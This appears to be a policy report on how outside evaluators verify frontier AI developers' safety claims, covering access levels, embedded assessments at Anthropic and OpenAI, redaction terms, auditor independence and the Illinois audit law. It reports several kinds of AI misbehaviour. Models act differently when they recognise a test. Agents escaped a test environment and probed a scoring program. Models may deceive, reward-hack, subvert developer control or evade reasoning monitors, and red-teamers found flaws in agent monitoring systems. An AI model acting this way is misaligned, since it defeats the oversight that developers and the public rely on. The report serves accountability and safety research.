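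Evaluation awareness weakens the claim about tests in particular. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need to examine and alter a model's internal activity to deal with this problem. A tester could suppress the internal signals associated with being tested and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo cites the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a case where testers steered a model this way.

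A developer that writes its own claims may choose ones that are easy to prove. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to let evaluators explain where their conclusions differ from those of company employees. Even then, confirming a claim establishes only that claim. UK AISI has said that outside tests can verify companies' claims, but that the science is too young for them to certify a system as safe.

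### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels. Black-box access, the lowest, lets evaluators send prompts and read replies but not look inside the model. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further. White-box access lets them fully examine and change its internal activity.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
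|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the model's reasoning, checkpoints, versions without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | System prompt, outline of the training data, details of safeguards, and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Adds detailed descriptions of the company's testing methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
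| AL3 | Adds white-box access | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The three levels are an interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, and Charnock and colleagues accept that others may read the code differently. They consider AL1 the minimum for companies that signed the code. Some of the best-known recent assessments were short by that standard. METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra.

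AL1 would let a verifier run new tests and repeat some of the developer's. But it provides only the developer's assertions about its internal runs, so the verifier couldn't tell whether any had been left out. AL3 would help much more, because the verifier could read the full reports and transcripts. None of the levels includes a check that the developer releases the same model that was tested, so the verifier would have to negotiate that separately.

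Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could offer AL2 now. When their paper came out in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing, since OpenAI agreed in November to let the research company Goodfire analyse the internals of its models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that having evaluators work inside a company can combine deeper access with stronger security.

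Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could leak ways round the safeguards, misuse a version of the model that refuses nothing, or unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical protections for remote evaluations, which have to protect the evaluator as well as the company's data. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that sets out the risks of different types of access. Companies can reduce many of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, and showing them the most sensitive documents only on site. These measures take staff time, which a company close to a launch may not want to spare.

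### How much confidence can an audit give?

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions, while the access levels describe what an evaluator can see and do.

| Level | What the audit requires | Confidence it gives | Can companies reach it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company and a focus on a particular system | Limited, because much depends on the company's information being accurate | Yes; recommended as a starting point for frontier AI generally |
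| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risks across the company | Greater | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and scrutiny of the company's full range of systems, processes and risks | Greater still | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL-4 | The most demanding scrutiny, with the least reliance on trust | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

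At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the company's word that it released the model it tested. At AAL-4, an auditor would need proof, which would probably require better versions of the secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs that are still too cumbersome for routine use. Brundage and colleagues recommend research funding and early trials to make the two highest levels practical. Until then, a company determined to deceive might get past even a good audit, so an auditor should state which facts it took on trust.

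AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, so many existing assessments presumably fall below it. Moving a company to AAL-2 would change what the auditor looks at. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from a test of one component, because its security and decision-making matter too.

Any conclusion can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A finding about the invented cyber test, for example, might apply only to a model with a particular hash, system prompt and filter setting. If the developer loosened the filter, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the tests that the change affects.

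## What have evaluators inside the companies been allowed to see and publish?

An outsider usually has to get inside the company to look for abandoned test runs or see which model a server loads. GovAI dates the first embedded assessment at a leading AI developer to March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in more teams, but the terms differ considerably in what evaluators can examine and what they can tell the public.

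### The first reviews

In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the exercise found several new vulnerabilities, some of which no longer exist. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to GovAI, Anthropic fixed one vulnerability within 24 hours of METR identifying it, and METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would probably not have found it.

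The public learned much less than Anthropic did. METR gave the company a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR's public account does not describe any formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault.

Evaluators can also get sensitive information without working inside a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote the public report, but the companies decided which non-public facts it could include. GovAI notes that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

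METR and Redwood Research did two jobs inside OpenAI that summer. In the first, from 21 July to 11 August, they each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that "never left the premises". They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

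OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The faults in monitoring matter for release tests too. Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 5.5 would be caught pursuing a hidden task depends on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A developer can report an accurate detection rate from its own trials and still miss a way to evade the monitor.

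### The Hugging Face investigation

The second job was to investigate how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to a Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

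GovAI reports that, even with more time on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to error-prone AI agents. They still reached an informative conclusion about motive, finding that the agents under investigation had largely been trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. METR's *Featured Research* dates the investigators' report to 26 August.

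The report went further than the summary of the monitoring review by describing the investigators' methods and evidence, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. However, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

OpenAI's comments also led METR and Redwood to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Although the redactions are marked, readers cannot tell which other sentences would have been blunter if METR and Redwood did not need the company to invite them back.

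### September's promises and October's negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not accurately cover all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the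 two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies leave room for companies to control much of what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If most of the evidence inside a company is confidential, this can give the company almost as much power as a right to approve the whole report.

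The companies' main worry was that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

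When evaluators work on site, the company can control their devices, log what they do and prevent them from taking copies. GovAI also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could be less likely to pass on secrets than an employee who is free to move straight to a rival. These restrictions address much of the concern about theft but not about publication, since a secret in a public report reaches every competitor at once.

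### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

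Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which include the same three subjects that are off limits. METR can publicly describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information. The evaluators had no such right in the summer's monitoring review at OpenAI.

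Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights, but its access is closer to an employee's.

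SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. The word "embedded" could therefore cover anything from METR's broad access to a single-chapter review that Anthropic can keep from the public. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face in October.

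Some security professionals doubted that six people could do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that something would go unreviewed. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those examiners work in teams and follow procedures established over decades. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard. Both men work for companies that sell security services.

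The team's size matters less if its task is well defined. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, according to GovAI, and a plant changes much more slowly than an AI company. Six evaluators could probably examine one set of release tests thoroughly, but they could not also watch every training run, internal agent and security control, so they will need to state in their reports what they did not examine.

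### An informative report with much of its evidence removed

METR published another report on Anthropic on 5 November. METR had been reviewing the company's data since 12 August to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work was separate from the new embedded programme. The report still shows what an evaluator can learn from deep access and how much of that a company may remove.

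METR saw data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and informal staff polls, and it interviewed researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration, though METR was very unsure of that figure. METR gave little weight to the staff polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, but individual productivity is a poor guide to the speed of a whole company.

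Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 times, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models it had included. An outsider who checked only the system card's calculations could have confirmed the 1.7 figure without learning that newer data existed.

The difference could affect a safety decision. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and METR's API-based review was consistent with that. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy. The report's range is too wide to settle this, because it includes 1.3 times, which is well below a doubling. But the two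 reviews show how much an evaluator's conclusion can depend on access.

METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that the public therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than was ideal. For example, METR reported no sign of any major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR was not confident in the conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review.

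McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is stronger than trade secrecy alone, but a company could use it to withhold almost any detailed evidence about the speed of AI research, so it matters that someone besides the company can judge whether a particular redaction is necessary.

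### OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Goodfire

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said that, depending on the assessment, evaluators could get access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and could talk to the staff responsible for them.

A six-person team from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about whether a model might subvert its developer's control. It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and how easily subversion could be detected. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI can limit access for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual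 property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Information from employees needs confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. According to thezvi, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

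METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. METR can sample monitoring data, checkpoints and records of the model's attempts, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The search covers failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

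Goodfire will use its analysis of model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks the work resembles contracting. It could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an independent check of OpenAI's claims.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests

The fourth organisation, the non-profit lab Transluce, has the task closest to verifying a developer's tests. It will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and examine the alignment evaluations the company runs after a model's initial training. These test for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its developer intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim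 is to find out how well the evaluations capture such behaviour.

Transluce will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. OpenAI will also provide selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents setting out its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Transluce can run some of its own tests and tools on the models.

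This would allow a much better check than reading a system card. Suppose OpenAI's evaluation found deception in 2 of 1,000 conversations. Transluce could read the other 998 transcripts for lies the grader missed, and compare what the model told the user with its private reasoning. It could then run its own deception test on the same model. If that test found ten times as many lies, Transluce could investigate whether its own scenarios were unusually provocative or OpenAI's were too easy.

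The transcripts should help show whether OpenAI ran its tests and graded them properly, and the safety case should show how it used the results. It will be harder to establish whether OpenAI reported everything, because OpenAI selects the evaluations. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The published terms also do not include any check that the models customers use are the ones OpenAI tested.

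Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse reasonable requests. But Transluce can request only what it knows about, and its published terms do not mention interviews with the people who designed the evaluations.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in such a model, it could warn the company but not the public, unless it could show the same weakness in a released model. Under this rule, the public would probably not have heard about a similar finding on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

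OpenAI can also request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information" from the report, a category that could cover nearly everything Transluce sees. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails.

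Transluce calls the exercise a first step and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

The table compares the main agreements. Completed reviews are not included.

| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Contact with company staff | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
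| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, under Amodei's September commitment | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can object in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | One review | More limited access than METR's | Anthropic must approve | Part of the approval |
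| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Pre-approved employees; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Largest reinforcement learning run; a monitor assessment to follow | Unclear | Unclear | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks | No interviews listed in the published terms | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
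| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Some findings as work progresses | Confidential information |

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Several safety researchers said that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

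This restriction could seriously weaken a review. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", but an engineer who knows about an abandoned test may not want to mention it if the first step is to tell the company.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise". He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, so he may have a grievance, but his role as technical contact also gave him unusual knowledge of how such an investigation works. Transluce's description of its access supports his main point.

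OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

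The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might begin with small pilots, but not why it promised employee-like access in September. Despite the same lack of standards, Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier. Even so, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements as valuable work that nobody forced the company to allow, but thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment.

### How the terms compare with GovAI's recommendations

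GovAI published its paper on embedded assessments in September, before either company had announced detailed terms. It sets out seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what legal and practical terms to agree on, what to publish and where to take serious concerns. Its recommendations are not an accepted standard, and no law requires either company to follow them.

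The paper recommends a scope that covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and model alignment. METR's remit at Anthropic appears broad enough for all three. OpenAI's four agreements concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None is mainly about containing agents, although the Hugging Face attack began when agents escaped their test environment.

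The paper recommends that evaluators combine direct access to systems with interviews and internal documents, because each can expose gaps in the others. For example, engineers may admit in interviews that they ignore alerts at weekends, although the company has written that staff review every alert within an hour. The paper also recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees doing similar work, and that a company give a specific reason when it refuses a request. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this, apart from the excluded subjects. OpenAI decides each of Transluce's requests, and the published terms do not require it to give a reason.

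A fixed review period is easier for both sides to plan, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected, as METR and Redwood would have if OpenAI had held them to two days. A flexible review can continue until the evaluators have enough evidence, though the two sides may disagree about when that is. GovAI prefers a continuous presence because models, tools and permissions change so often, but only Anthropic has committed to one. Transluce's six weeks may be enough to examine a handful of evaluations, but its conclusions could be out of date by the next major model.

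If evaluators cannot be present continuously, a company that chooses when to invite them may do so when it expects good results. Regular visits reduce this problem but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits let evaluators see more ordinary conditions, but are difficult to arrange when evaluators need vetting and special equipment. The paper therefore suggests regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. OpenAI and Transluce have planned a second assessment but have not announced a regular schedule.

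The agreed terms should also protect evaluators from legal action over honest work within the scope of the review, and preserve any right they have to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds evidence of lawbreaking may have to risk a lawsuit to warn the public.

GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. It also recommends that evaluators have editorial control and say whether redactions affect their conclusions, and that the developer publish how it plans to respond to their recommendations. Anthropic's redaction rules are the closest to this. Apollo and Transluce can also explain the effect of redactions, but OpenAI can remove a wider range of information. Neither the March nor the July review would have met GovAI's standard, because the public received only short accounts of long private reports.

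Finally, the paper recommends that serious findings go to a senior employee who is accountable for the response, and then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remains unresolved. Transluce's direct route to the Safety and Security Committee largely meets this recommendation, and is more formal than anything METR described in March. The paper also proposes telling a government body about the most serious unresolved dangers. Transluce's published terms do not provide for that, and GovAI accepts that such a term may be difficult to negotiate while companies can decline to host evaluators.

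## Who should choose, pay and supervise the evaluators?

Anthropic decides each evaluator's tier, OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests to grant, and either company can decline to invite an evaluator back. An evaluator who writes a harsh report on a developer could therefore lose access or future invitations, even if everyone involved is honest.

The most familiar pressure on evaluators is financial. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $3 million a year and both expect the work to last five years. If a critical report in the first year leads the developer to hire another firm, the auditor loses $12 million in later fees. That prospect can discourage criticism even if the developer never threatens to leave. The developer can also look for a lenient auditor before signing a contract, or limit the work to subjects on which it expects to do well. There are so few frontier developers that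 each client matters a great deal. An auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

An evaluator that takes no payment can still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic did not pay METR to review Opus 5.5, but METR cannot do such work without models and records that only the developer can provide. METR and Redwood acknowledged a similar pressure when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. A rule that covered only fees would still let the developer choose and dismiss its evaluator.

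### Four ways to appoint an evaluator

A developer can hire any evaluator it likes or choose one from an official register. A public body can instead assign and pay the evaluator, perhaps from a fund that all developers contribute to, or government staff can run the tests themselves.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires | Weak: the developer chooses, pays and can replace the evaluator | High if the developer wants a searching review | Fast once both sides sign | The contract protects the developer's secrets | The developer pays |
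| Developer hires from a register | Somewhat better: officials can remove bad evaluators, but the developer still chooses | The register can set a minimum | Fast once the register exists | As above, plus the register's rules | The developer pays, and someone must fund the register |
| Public body or pooled fund assigns and pays | Strong against the developer | Depends on having enough qualified evaluators | Slower, because the body must check for conflicts | Harder: the developer has to admit people it did not choose | A levy on developers, or taxes |
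| Government tests directly | Strong against the developer, but open to political pressure | Secret knowledge, but difficulty in hiring | Depends on staffing | Good for state secrets; the public may learn little | Taxes |

METR, Apollo and Transluce came to work inside the companies because developers were free to choose their evaluators, and a developer that wants to find its faults can pick a demanding one. Khan names rotation and independent selection as the standard remedies when a developer doesn't want to find them. In the invented example, a three-year limit on each auditor would reduce the future fees it could lose from $12 million to $6 million in its first year, and to nothing in its final year. But each new auditor has to spend time learning how the company works.

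OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law favours private assessors certified by CAISI. A California bill would create a register of AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition told legislators that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give businesses. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacked objective standards, and the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, also opposed it. The Chamber had a point, since Khan also finds that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI. If the register listed only a few auditors, officials would hesitate to remove one.

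The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

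The study suggests that letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors can distort even a simple measurement. The researchers changed several things at once, however, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Emissions are also far easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people, and an AI auditor with no conflict of interest could still be wrong.

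A developer would reasonably worry that an evaluator it admits might soon work for a rival. The body that assigns evaluators could let the developer object to a particular person for a stated reason, but not choose the replacement.

Khan thinks direct government testing deserves more attention. Schemes that certify private assessors, such as the one the US government uses for cloud services, suit work that is too much for officials to handle themselves. But there are roughly five frontier developers, so the government might be able to start sooner and stay independent more easily by doing the testing itself. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, or $20 million per developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlined a gradual path in which public institutes and other third parties would test models, and regulators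 might eventually use the results to authorise release.

OpenAI's blueprint warns against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper". Government testers have conflicts of interest too. Khan expects that CAISI will need staff who have worked at the companies it tests, and that it will therefore need rules on when they must recuse themselves and how long they must wait before moving between CAISI and those companies. Politicians can also interfere, as the White House reportedly did when it briefly opposed Britain's early access to American models.

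### Crash tests that carmakers did not commission

American car insurers fund their own testing body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they have a financial interest in learning which cars protect people poorly. The institute generally buys cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a small-overlap test. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the driver's-side quarter of its front, much as it would if it clipped a tree. The government's frontal crash test used the car's full width. The first results, published that August, covered 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, all legally on sale. Only two earned the top rating of "good". One was "acceptable", and the other eight were "marginal" or "poor".

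Manufacturers responded by strengthening their cars, but often more on the driver's side than the passenger's. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with "good" driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a "good" passenger-side rating. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year.

The 2012 results are good evidence that an independently funded body that chooses its own tests can find serious faults that official tests miss. The 2016 results point to a risk in publishing a fixed AI benchmark, because a developer that knows the questions can improve its answers to them and little else. Independent evaluators therefore need to vary their tests and keep some secret.

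The comparison with AI fails in three ways. An evaluator can buy the same car that customers drive, but buying access to a model does not provide its training records, its unreleased versions or a copy with the safeguards off. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a car cannot do. Finally, car insurers have a long history of claims showing which crashes injure people, whereas an AI insurer would have few past claims to guide its choice of tests. An insurer-funded institute could therefore do useful work on released products, such as testing whether shopping agents resist fraud, but it would need a developer's permission or a law to examine what happens before release.

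### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. Boeing engineers in this role helped certify the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

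An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had too little knowledge of MCAS and too little involvement to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, from September 2020, gave more detail on the conflict of interest facing Boeing employees who represented the FAA. It cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of these employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

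The committee also found that Boeing had withheld important test results. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency.

Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for this work, but Boeing still pays the salaries of those it selects.

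The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so using only civil servants as evaluators would not have solved the whole problem. Government testers therefore also need some protection, such as a right to publish their findings or take them to a body outside the agency.

American AI developers do not certify models on the government's behalf, because the government does not issue certificates for them. The nearest equivalents are the company-run tests that regulators rely on in the European Union and China. Aviation also had detailed safety standards and decades of experience applying them, so investigators could say fairly precisely what Boeing should have disclosed. An AI developer could withhold an equally alarming result without breaking a comparable rule. Delegation is also harder to justify in AI, because a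 regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to watch, whereas the FAA oversees an enormous number of certification tasks.

### What the existing rules make evaluators check

An evaluator might check whether a developer follows its own rules, whether its tests are any good, or whether a particular model is safe to release. A developer could do well on one of these checks and badly on the others.

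From 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) will require a yearly independent audit of each developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026.

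Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The audit provisions do not require developers to change auditors periodically, so a developer can keep a friendly auditor indefinitely or replace a critical one after a year. The ban on result-based fees would not prevent the $12 million loss in the invented example.

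The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Each developer writes its own framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept its promises. If a developer promises in its framework to run a cyber test before every release, it could ask the same ten easy questions each time and comply. The auditor might still object, because this part of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Presenting the ten easy questions as strong evidence of safety could break that rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

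The audit is not designed to stop a bad release. A model released in February might first appear in an audit report the following January, when the developer may already have replaced it. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted version. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar proposal, recommends filing an unredacted copy of a developer's safety reports with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. Penalties under the act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

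**California.** California, by contrast, will supervise AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire any. Governor Newsom approved two laws on the subject in September 2026.

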